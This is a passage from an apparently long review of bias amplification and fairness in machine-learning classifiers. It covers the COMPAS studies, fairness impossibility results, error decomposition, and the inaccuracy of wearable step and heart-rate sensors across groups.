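Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) give an example in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, using records from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They labelled defendants high-risk if COMPAS had scored them six or more out of ten, then trained a logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model, on those records. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions, an increase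 too large to explain by chance. They report a similar result for mortgage applications.

Their explanation is that arrests reflect racial bias, so a model trained to predict them accurately will treat traits associated with being Black as signs of risk. This explains why a model would reproduce the difference, but not why it would enlarge it. A more likely cause of the widening is the cut-off used to turn scores into decisions. When the group label is one of the inputs, logistic regression normally gives each group an average score on the training data equal to the group's base rate. If race was an input here, most of the widening must have come from the cut-off.

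Wang and Russakovsky had already looked at COMPAS and found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off. The two results are compatible because Wang and Russakovsky compared COMPAS's own scores with whether people reoffended, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared a new model's predictions with COMPAS's scores. The earlier result means that a cut-off need not widen a gap, even where base rates differ. Wang and Russakovsky also found a large gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, even though there was little amplification.

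### Too much weight on weak inputs

The explanation so far applies even to an ideal model. Leino and colleagues also describe a fault in training, which arises when a model has many weak inputs and few training examples.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with rough weights for the inputs and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's error. An ideal model would give a noisy input little weight. For instance, if two inputs differ equally between the classes but one has ten times the variance, the noisier one should get a tenth of the weight. Leino and colleagues found that with few examples, gradient descent gives noisy inputs more weight than an ideal model would. The excess on one input has little effect, but if several hundred weak inputs all favour the same outcome, the excesses add up and the model predicts that outcome too often.

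They tested this on artificial data in which both outcomes were equally common, so the best possible classifier would have no skew. The trained models still over-predicted the outcome that most of the weak inputs pointed to. The skew grew with the number of weak inputs and shrank as the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,000. Changing the training method gave the clearest evidence about the cause. A type of model called a support vector machine showed the skew when they trained it with gradient descent, but little skew when they used a different method.

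Removing weak inputs often helped on real data. In the prostate dataset, 51% of cases belonged to the larger class, but the model assigned about 98% to it and was right only 53% of the time. Keeping only the most influential inputs reduced the excess in predictions for that class from 47 percentage points to 10 and raised accuracy to 90%. In the colon dataset, the excess barely changed, from 23.1 points to 22.6.

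Researchers can tell the two causes apart by removing the skew and measuring the change in accuracy. If the skew comes from a cut-off on the best available scores, accuracy will fall, whereas it can rise if the model was overweighting some inputs.

Leino and colleagues measured an excess of one predicted outcome across everyone, so applying their idea to gaps between groups takes a further step. A model might use many weak signs of a low-activity day, such as few steps between nine and ten in the evening, and people with joint problems might show more of these signs than others do. Giving the signs too much weight would then lower these people's scores more than other people's, including before days when they turn out to be active. A model with 48 hourly inputs and thousands of user-days should have less of this problem than one with hundreds of inputs and 100 examples. But neural networks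 also build many internal features, and in one that judged the attractiveness of faces, removing the weak ones cut the excess from 7.7 points to 0.2.

### When the group is easier to recognise than the outcome

A model may also use group membership as a shortcut. If users with a condition have fewer high-activity days, and the condition is easy to detect in the inputs, the model can quickly reduce its error by detecting the condition. Withholding the group label doesn't prevent this if the inputs contain a **proxy**, something else that reveals the group. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about photographs, where gender or race is usually part of the image itself rather than a separate label that a developer could delete. The same may be true of a health condition in sensor recordings.

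The most careful test is *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022). They used standard datasets of small images and randomly divided the kinds of object into positive and negative classes. They then created two groups by inverting some of the images, like photographic negatives, which let them set each group's base rate exactly. In one main experiment, 20% of the inverted images and 80% of the ordinary ones were positive. Inversion was also very easy to detect, with a network recognising it 100% of the time in one dataset and 96% in another.

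They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's formula and repeated each experiment at least 20 times. Repetition matters because Wang and Russakovsky had found that networks with the same design and similar accuracy can differ a lot in amplification, depending only on their random starting settings. Wang and Russakovsky also found that 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked reported a fairness measure without error bars.

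Amplification generally increased with the difference in base rates, then disappeared when the group determined the class completely, since no larger difference was possible. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the base rates were equal. But if the base rates are exactly equal and the formula covers both classes, y is 0 throughout and the changes in the two classes cancel, so the measured amplification is zero whatever the model predicts. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gap arising when base rates are equal, as seems to have happened with hypertension in MyHeart Counts.

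The timing of the amplification fits the idea of a shortcut. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks were already accurate on images that matched their group's usual class, such as positive ordinary images, but did very badly on the exceptions. As training continued, they improved on the exceptions and amplification fell, though it rose slightly again towards the end.

Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, making inversion the outcome to predict and the kind of object the group. The outcome was now easier to recognise than the group, and early in training the networks understated the difference in the data instead of exaggerating it. In another experiment, they blended two pictures into each image, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks reduced the bias when the class picture was clearer and amplified it when the group picture was clearer,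 and the amplification grew as the group became easier to see. This is good causal evidence because the researchers changed how hard the group was to recognise relative to the class while holding the base rates fixed.

Hall and colleagues found that amplification was lowest at a medium network capacity and rose at lower and higher capacities, whether they varied the number of layers, the width of the layers or the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They suggest that small networks can learn little beyond the easy group signal, while large ones can learn both signals and use the group to become more confident. Amplification was lowest with a penalty nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the most accurate model. It eventually fell with more training data, but it was also low with very little data, perhaps because the networks had not yet learned the difference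 between the groups.

These experiments used only images, two classes and two groups. Many of the detailed results also come from very large differences in base rates. A split of 20% and 80% is a DIR of 0.25, far from parity. The capacity experiments ranged from equal base rates to complete separation, but their charts show only splits from 30% and 70% to 10% and 90%. Few groups of wearable users are likely to differ that much, or to be as easy to tell apart as a photograph and its negative. Whether the shortcut matters for watch data depends on whether a few days of steps reveal a person's condition more clearly than they reveal how active the next day will be, which these experiments can't determine.

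### Shared models and error gaps

Training choices can also affect how much a model amplifies gaps in error, as distinct from gaps in prediction rates. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for the errors of simplified models and checked them in experiments. They divided the error gap between two groups under a shared model by the gap when each group had its own model, so a ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap.

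Amplification could happen even when the groups were the same size and no misleading input was linked to either. In those experiments, the groups differed in how the inputs related to the correct answer, so one set of weights could not suit both. In the tests that varied training time, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and smaller ones generally reduced it. Longer training strengthened both effects, and very short training produced neither. Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training, but they measured prediction rates, and their images contained an obvious group signal that the networks could learn first.

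Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones in the training data. Separate models for each colour had very different error rates. A shared model did about equally well on both colours, because it could apply what it learned from the more accurately labelled red digits to the green ones.

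## The view that unequal error rates follow from base rates, noise and sample size

A model can make more mistakes for one group even if it was trained as well as possible. The outcome may be rarer in that group, the inputs may be less informative for its members, or too few of them may have taken part for a model to learn from their data. On this view, if a watch misses more active days among women than among men, researchers should first work out how large a gap any model would have produced from the same data. Most of the mathematics behind this view comes from disputes about courts and lending, but it applies to any yes-or-no prediction.

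The usual standard for errors is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as equal false negative and false positive rates across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that people who truly have the favourable outcome are equally likely to be recognised in every group. Hardt and colleagues preferred these standards to equal selection rates, which a lender could meet by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another. When base rates differ, equal selection rates also rule out a perfect predictor, which always satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors.

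### The identity that links the error rates

Real predictors make errors, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a simple equation that limits how equal those errors can be. It uses four quantities for a single group: the base rate p, the false negative rate FNR, the false positive rate FPR, and the positive predictive value PPV, which is the share of the model's yes predictions that are correct.

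Suppose the prediction is whether a day is a high-activity day. A share p of the group's days are, and the model finds p × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct yes it also makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.6 means two wrong for every three right. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged days as a share of all days. The false positive rate counts them as a share of low-activity days only, so the last step is to divide by 1 − p:

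FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. All three measures can match only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

The earlier example with calibrated scores fits the equation. The scores were 0.6 or 0.4 in group A and 0.6 or 0.3 in group B, with a cut-off of 0.5.

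| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False negative rate | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.32 |

For group B, the equation gives 0.36/0.64 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.33 = 0.125. When the model predicts an active day, it is equally likely to be right in both groups, but it misses two-thirds of group B's active days and two-fifths of group A's.

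Chouldechova also showed how such a gap leads to unequal treatment when prison sentences depend on a risk score. The same calculation works for exercise goals. If the app sets a goal of 10,000 steps when it classifies a day as active and 6,000 when it doesn't, the average goal for a truly active day is 8,400 steps in group A and about 7,330 in group B. The difference between the groups equals the 4,000 steps between the goals multiplied by the gap in false negative rates.

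Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the software replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so even with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

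Calibration does not guarantee equal PPVs. With a cut-off of 0.35, the PPV would be 0.50 in group A and 0.60 in group B. Moving a shared cut-off is also unlikely to equalise the error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score in groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, where the error rates differ at every cut-off.

### The same conflict in scores and selection rates

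The conflict remains even without a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements for the scores themselves. The scores should be calibrated within each group, people with the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it.

These three requirements conflict unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its truly active days and y the average score of the rest. In a calibrated group, the average of all scores equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must also be equal, except when prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the example, active days have an average score of 0.52 in group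 A and 0.40 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

There is a similar conflict with equal selection rates, which matters here because the DIR compares selection rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that equal selection rates and equal error rates are compatible when base rates are equal, and that the trouble begins when they are not. A group's selection rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is therefore:

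(difference in base rates) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the two error rates add up to 1, in which case the model does no better than picking days at random. So if the base rates differ, a useful model with equal error rates must have a DIR other than 1.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reviews later extensions, which show that when base rates differ, any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict. Equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. The paper also proves that developers cannot avoid these conflicts by hiding the group from a model. If they transform the inputs until they reveal nothing about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, the inputs no longer help to predict the outcome.

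Developers can still choose one standard and accept the drawbacks. Hardt and colleagues' method keeps the trained model but changes how its scores are turned into decisions, using different rules for each group and sometimes a random choice. In the example, with groups of equal size, the solution with the lowest average error labels as active all of group B's days with a score of 0.6 and a random 23% of those with 0.3, but only a random 81% of group A's days with 0.6. In both groups, the model then misses 52% of active days and wrongly flags 32% of the others. Average error rises from 36% to about 41%, and days labelled active are now truly active 60% of the time in group A but only 46% in group B.

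Whether this is worthwhile depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to follow-up, while calibration may matter most for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold. A random choice is easier to accept for a step goal than for a medical alert, where two people with identical readings could get different advice.

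### What the impossibility results do not show about training

These results apply to any imperfect predictor. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the results hold however the scores are produced, including by human judgement. The equations compare two groups at one moment, so they cannot show that training made a gap larger.

A variation on the example makes the separation clear. The true positives in a group equal its base rate times 1 − FNR, and they also equal its selection rate times PPV. If two groups have the same PPV, it follows that:

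DIR of the predictions = DIR of the labels × (1 − FNR in group B)/(1 − FNR in group A)

Suppose that, with better inputs, the model missed only 40% of group B's active days, as in group A, and the PPV stayed at 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B, original model | Group B, better inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
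| DIR (labels: 0.72) | | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Both versions satisfy Chouldechova's equation and have unequal false positive rates, but only the original model amplifies the difference in prediction rates. Citing the impossibility theorems therefore does not answer a finding of amplification.

Unequal base rates alone force a model to have unequal error rates or unequal PPVs, but not necessarily unequal error rates. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) identified a case in which the PPVs differ and the error rates do not. If active days look the same in the inputs for every group, and so do inactive days, then any unaware model (one that is not given group membership) will have equal error rates, however good or bad it is. When an unaware model has clearly unequal error rates, the groups must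 therefore differ in how the outcome shows up in the inputs, whatever their base rates.

Training does affect which standard gives way. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a model trained only to reduce its average error will be nearly calibrated within each group if it performs nearly as well as the best possible score, one that uses both the inputs and the group label. For squared error, the average calibration error in a group is at most:

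2 × √(excess error/the group's share of the data)

With an excess error of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.03 for a group that makes up half the data and 0.09 for one that makes up 5%, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. In experiments with income records and the Florida court data behind the COMPAS dispute, scores were fairly close to calibrated, even without the group label.

Liu and colleagues also proved that as such a model approaches the best possible score, its average scores for people with the same true outcome must differ between groups. The size of the gap depends on how noisy the task is and how much base rates differ. Ordinary training thus tends to favour calibration over equal error rates. But the best possible score already has the gap that training approaches, so this is not amplification.

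Amplification has to be measured directly, because it can't be inferred from a model's accuracy. Picking days at random, at each group's own base rate, is less accurate than most models but does not amplify the difference between groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that COMPAS probably widened the racial difference in its data at least as much as their own model did, because other studies have found models like theirs to be more accurate than COMPAS, but lower accuracy does not support that conclusion.

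### What accuracy alone conceals

In the example, the model selects group B too rarely but has a lower total error there, with 68% accuracy compared with 60% in group A. A "no" is a safer guess in group B because active days are rarer there. Always saying no would be right 64% of the time in group B, so the model adds only four points, compared with ten in group A. An audit that reported only accuracy would leave this out, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the model serves group B better.

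The scores explain the whole difference in error rates. Predictions for days with scores of 0.6 or 0.4 are wrong 40% of the time in both groups. Predictions for days with a score of 0.3 are wrong only 30% of the time, and all of those days are in group B. Pfohl and colleagues argue that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, and that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. Where the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for everyone, they suggest reweighting the data so that the groups have similar inputs before comparing them. In wearable data, this would mean comparing women and men who had similar step counts over the previous 48 hours. Reweighting cannot correct labels that are themselves wrong for one group.

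A published accuracy figure is still useful if the audit adds two more numbers for each group, the base rate and the selection rate. As shares of all the group's days:

missed active days = (total error + base rate − selection rate)/2

wrongly flagged days = (total error − base rate + selection rate)/2

For group B these give 0.24 and 0.08, which are enough to recover both error rates.

### Bias, variance and noise

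Error rates can show a gap between groups but not what caused it. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests based only on groups, outcomes and predictions cannot distinguish some very different underlying situations. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to learn more by splitting each group's error into three parts.

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of users. **Noise** is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. **Bias**, in this statistical sense, is the error that comes from the typical model differing from that best prediction, often because the model is too simple. **Variance** is the error that comes from individual models differing from the typical one, depending on which users happened to be in the sample. The expected gap between two groups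 is then:

gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|

For yes-or-no errors, the variance term can be negative because an unusual model may be right where the typical model is wrong. The differences between groups can also cancel out, so a gap of zero does not mean that the groups face the same difficulties.

Training on more examples reduces variance but does little to reduce bias and nothing to reduce noise. Reducing bias requires a different model, and reducing noise requires new inputs. If the scores in the example are the best that step counts allow, all of the error is noise, and a model trained on a million more users would still miss two-thirds of group B's active days. Adding heart rate or work schedule as an input might help. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information unless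 its predictions for at least one group are worse than the best possible.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 32,561 census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. High earners were rarer among women, and the results resembled those for group B. The model's error rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for women than for men, but it missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating the curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four points in false negatives and eight in false positives. Sample size therefore explained part of the false negative gap and apparently almost none of the false positive gap.

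Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men. Because the gap was larger in managerial jobs, new inputs with more detail about those jobs might explain women's pay better.

Their hospital example is closer to health monitoring, and it is evidence that base rates and sample size do not fully explain unequal error rates. The model used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict deaths. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but very different error rates. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the most accurate predictions. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Some of the gaps shrank with more data.

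Noise is difficult to measure directly, however. In the census data, one method put the lowest possible error for men between 10% and 19%, and another between 0.1% and 4%, so at least one must be wrong. Both gave higher upper limits for men than for women, which supports the direction of the difference but not its size. Variance is easier to estimate because researchers can retrain a model on different samples of users.

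A model's higher error rate for one group may not have a biological cause, even when more data from that group does not reduce it. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model that did worse for women on some diseases, including collapsed lung, even when researchers trained it only on women. Later experiments suggested that the cause was peculiarities of the datasets rather than anatomy, which had seemed a likely reason.

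### When sharing a model widens the gap

Noise, bias and variance can all produce an error gap without amplification. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested for amplification by comparing a shared model with separate ones. The expected disparity is the gap between the separate models, and the observed disparity is the gap under the shared one. Subramonian and colleagues later named the ratio ADD, for amplification of difficulty disparity:

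ADD = observed disparity/expected disparity

If separate models were wrong on 15% of men's days and 20% of women's, the expected disparity would be five percentage points. If a shared model were wrong on 14% of men's days and 22% of women's, the observed disparity would be eight points, and the ADD would be 8/5, or 1.6.

Bell and Sagun built an image task with two equally large groups and equal base rates. In one group, the model had to distinguish two kinds of picture that were easy for it to tell apart, such as flowers and aquatic mammals. The other group used a harder pair. They repeated this with 30 combinations. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, had an average ratio of 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, an older and simpler network, had a ratio of 0.84, though it may have narrowed the gap only by doing badly on both groups. Neither unequal base rates nor unequal group sizes can explain the amplification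 by ResNet-18. Bell and Sagun attribute it to networks learning simple patterns first, which favors the group for which those patterns work.

The task was artificial because the two groups had almost nothing in common, so training one model on both offered little benefit. A second test showed that sharing a model can widen some error gaps and narrow others. It used photographs of faces, with the same number of people and the same mix of ages for each race label. Sharing a model to estimate age widened the gap between people labelled Black and all but one of the other groups, but narrowed every gap between people labelled white and another group.

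### What the linear theory predicts and leaves out

Subramonian and colleagues wanted to predict the ADD from the data and the model's design, without having to train anything. They used ridge regression, which chooses one weight for each input so as to minimise:

average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalty λ discourages large weights. Each group has its own true weights, spread of inputs and amount of random error in the labels. To study model size, the researchers replaced the inputs with random mixtures of them, using the number of mixtures as a rough stand-in for the width of a neural network. They then derived formulas for the expected error with very large datasets, and simulations with as few as 400 examples agreed closely with these formulas.

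The effect of model size depended on the number of inputs. When there were more inputs than training examples, amplification peaked where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples, and it persisted in larger models. It was especially strong in large models when there were about as many inputs as examples. With fewer inputs than examples, the shared model's gap generally fell as the model grew and then levelled off. A model with 48 hourly step counts as inputs and thousands of user-days as training examples is far from the conditions where the theory predicts the most amplification.

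A strong penalty kept the ADD close to 1. When there were about as many parameters as examples, weakening the penalty first narrowed the gap and then widened it, so an intermediate penalty made it smallest. In this theory, stopping training early acts much like a strong penalty. Bell and Sagun's experiments with image networks gave rather different results.

| Design choice | Subramonian and colleagues' theory | Bell and Sagun's ResNet-18 |
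|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Effect depends on the number of inputs per example | Ratio fell almost to 1 |
| Stronger penalty on weights | Ratio moves towards 1 | Almost no effect |
| Shorter training | Ratio stays near 1 | Ratio peaked early, at about 1.2 |

The disagreement about training time matters most in practice, because the theory suggests that early stopping is safe while the experiments suggest that it is risky. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, give a reason to side with the experiments when one group is very small. They analysed gradient descent without assuming a linear model and showed that it can spend a long time learning little except the majority's pattern. In one test, where about 3% of the images belonged to the minority, they trained a network on the majority alone and then continued with all the data. The network's weights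 had to change by only 0.6%, but this took 469 more passes through the data because the minority had so little influence on each step. A developer who stopped when overall accuracy levelled off could easily miss this change. Bachoc and colleagues say that a general theory of bias amplification is still largely missing.

A linear theory cannot represent a network that learns its own features, and the preference for simple patterns would arise from that learning. The random mixtures that Subramonian and colleagues used often cannot reproduce even a single unit of an ordinary neural network. Their theory also covers models that predict a number and are judged by squared error, so it has no cut-off, false negatives or selection rate and cannot explain a change in the DIR. It assumes that inputs roughly follow bell curves and have no missing values, but step counts include many hours with no steps,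 and data go missing when people take their watches off.

The ADD can mislead when the expected disparity is small. In one simplified case, Subramonian and colleagues found that it equals c/|c − 1|, where c is the amount of label noise in one group divided by the amount in the other. The ADD is 11 when c is 1.1 but 2 when c is 2, even though the shared model's gap is nearly twice as large in the second case. Researchers should therefore report the expected disparity and the shared model's gap along with the ADD.

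Noise in the outcome can also distort the ADD. Subramonian and colleagues measured error against each group's true underlying pattern, so irreducible noise did not count towards either gap. Nobody knows that pattern for wearable users, so an audit would have to use the recorded labels. Suppose sharing a model raised a gap in squared error from 2 units to 4, and noise added 10 units to the same group's disadvantage. The measured gaps would be 12 and 14, and the ADD would fall from 2 to 1.17, even though sharing had still widened the gap by 2 units.

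In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, separate models raised the error rates of both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the same benefit of sharing a model that appeared with the coloured digits. Its experiments relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative in medical-image datasets. When tested against the correct labels, the shared models mostly recovered from the mislabelling, but the mislabelled group recovered less when the two groups were easier to tell apart from the images.

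## The view that the damage lies in sampling, sensors and signals that differ between groups

On this view, most of the damage happens before training, so a better training method would not repair it. A model can only learn from what a watch or phone recorded, and those recordings may already be worse for some groups than for others. Studies recruit some people and miss others, sensors read some bodies less accurately, and the same reading can mean different things in different groups.

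A small sensor fault can produce a large difference between groups' labels. Suppose two groups both take 8,000 steps a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000, and a high-activity day is one with more than 8,000 steps. Half of each group's days qualify. If the watch misses 10% of the steps in one group, only 38% of that group's recorded days qualify, and the DIR of the labels drops from 1 to 0.77, even though the two groups are equally active. A model that matched these labels would propagate the bias without amplifying it.

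### Who ends up in the data

In a review of personal sensing, Yfantidou and colleagues screened 957 papers published in one leading journal between 2018 and 2025 and found only 89 that measured whether a system worked equally well for different groups. Where papers gave the figures, the average sample had 395 people, of whom 124 (31%) were women, and the mean age was 34. Only about one paper in ten reported race, and in those papers 89% of participants were White. One team had too few non-White participants to test whether skin tone affected the detection of an irregular heartbeat.

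MyHeart Counts had about one woman for every five men, which was more lopsided than this average. But a model's errors on women depend more on how many women it is trained on than on their share of the sample. All else being equal, a study with 820 women and 4,100 men should serve women better than one with 60 of each.

People also drop out of the data after joining a study. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* required at least half of the possible readings for each input, which excluded many participants, especially patients. The excluded outpatients were slightly younger and had reported milder depression than those included.

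Gaps in wear can distort the base rate. Suppose 40% of a group's days are high-activity days, and its members wear their watches on 90% of those days but on only 60% of the others, perhaps because they leave the watch charging when they feel ill. Half of the recorded days will then be high-activity days. If another group has a true base rate of 50% and always wears the watch, the two groups will have equal rates in the data, although the true DIR is 0.8. Missing data can therefore hide a difference between groups as well as create one, and comparing a model's predictions with the recorded labels would not detect either problem.

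### Steps that watches miss

The best evidence of a sensor fault comes from tests in which someone counts steps by hand or from video. *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor* (Özel, Yakşi and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 adults aged 51 to 80 as they walked with and without various aids. *Step Count Accuracy of the Life Plus Connected Watch at Different Localizations* (Heizmann, Ollier and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy people with patients who had heart disease or peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* (Keppler, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had recently injured a leg with people who had not.

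| Study | Wrist device | Error in easier conditions | Error in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özel and colleagues | Apple Watch Series 8 | Unassisted: +1.9% | Forearm crutch: −9.5%; rolling walker: −36.4% |
| Heizmann and colleagues | Life Plus, version 2, at 3.2 km/h | Healthy: −5.3% | Heart disease: −13.1%; artery disease: −11.6% |
| Keppler and colleagues | Apple Watch Series 4 | Healthy, over 75: −8.5% | Injured, over 75: −21.8% |
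| Keppler and colleagues | Fitbit Charge 3 | Healthy, over 75: −14.3% | Injured, over 75: −29.0% |

The first row is the most convincing because the same people walked in every condition, so age and fitness can't explain the differences. They also took between 622 and 627 steps in six minutes each time, so they had not simply slowed down. The likely cause is that a wrist device relies on arm swing, and a rolling walker keeps the arms still. Pushing an oxygen trolley had no such effect (the error was 0.1%), although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise.

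Walking speed has a separate effect. On a treadmill at 1.6 km/h, the Apple Watch missed 16% of steps, but at twice that speed its average error was close to zero. A pedometer worn at the waist had an error within about 5% on all the six-minute walks, including those with the walker, but missed 45% of steps at the slowest treadmill speed. Moving the sensor to the waist would make step counts more accurate for people who use walkers but less accurate for people who walk very slowly.

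The comparison between patients and healthy people is weaker, because Heizmann and colleagues' study had only 34 participants and its healthy volunteers averaged 33 years old, while the two patient groups averaged 60 and 65. Oddly, the published wrist errors for healthy people and heart patients differ by 7.8 percentage points at all four speeds and for both versions of the watch. The figures probably come from a statistical model that assumes a constant gap. If so, they can't show whether the newer version or a faster walk reduced it.

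Keppler and colleagues found that the wrist devices often recorded no steps, in 17% of runs with the Apple Watch and 27% with the Fitbit. Walking speed had the largest influence on these zero readings, and age and injury mattered less. A sensor on the thigh missed roughly a fifth of steps in every group, injured or not, so the proportional differences between groups would stay about the same. Both wrist devices are several years old.

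*Accelerometers can correctly count orthopaedic patients' early post‐operative steps* reports that some devices can count steps correctly when patients use walking aids, but between 8.5% and 41.9% of trials produced no value, depending on the device. If software records a missing value as zero steps, an active day may look like a low-activity day, and if it discards the value, the person contributes less data.

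Older evidence is mixed. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) summarises 42 earlier reviews. One found that devices overcounted steps at walking speeds below one metre per second, while another described a Fitbit that recorded nothing at 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second.

These errors depend on how a person walks, and a diagnosis is only a rough guide to that. If one in ten people with joint problems used a rolling walker all the time and the rest walked normally, the watch would miss fewer than 4% of the group's steps. That error is too small to produce the DIR of 0.77 in the opening example, but the watch would still miss more than a third of the steps taken by people with walkers.

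### Optical heart rate

Optical heart rate sensors usually rely on green light, which melanin absorbs, so errors might be larger on darker skin. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) found this during exercise when they compared a Fitbit Charge 5 with a chest strap while 25 young adults cycled. At rest, the average error was 2.3 beats per minute for people with light skin and 3.0 for those with dark skin, a difference that chance could easily explain. During hard exercise, the average error was 3.5 for light skin, 14.9 for medium skin and 16.5 for dark skin.

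The group with light skin had eight people, all of them women, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of skin tone from that of sex. Errors in the dark-skin group during hard exercise had a standard deviation of 26.5 beats per minute, which suggests that a few readings were far off and many were fairly good.

Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured skin colour with a colorimeter, which is better than relying on an observer's judgement. Among 28 healthy adults, pigmentation did not predict the heart-rate error of an Apple or Garmin watch. It did predict the error of a third device, an armband, but the effect was only about one beat per minute.

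However, the researchers had removed outliers, or extreme errors, before this analysis. People with dark skin made up 36% of participants but produced 56% to 62% of the outliers, depending on the device. They also accounted for half of the Apple Watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the armband's, though not for a disproportionate share of the Garmin's. Outliers were only 1% to 3% of all readings, so the null result probably holds for ordinary readings. But it provides little evidence about the occasional large failures that may have driven Hung and colleagues' averages.

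The evidence on sex and body mass is also mixed. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, tested four watches on 58 adults. Average errors ranged from 2.5 beats per minute for the Apple Watch to 3.9 for the Fitbit. The size of the error did not differ significantly by sex or body mass index, but agreement with the chest strap was somewhat lower for women and for people with a higher body mass index, whose errors also leaned more in one direction. Percentage errors were higher for the darkest skin tone in the study (4.5%, against less than 3% for the others), but only four people had it. Unlike Hung and colleagues, the team found that errors shrank slightly as heart rate rose.

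*Accuracy of smartwatches for the remote assessment of exercise capacity* likewise found no convincing link between heart rate error and sex, weight or skin type. With only 15 participants, it could rule out a very large difference but not a moderate one. For the Garmin, its results are compatible with errors up to 5.5 percentage points larger in men or slightly larger in women.

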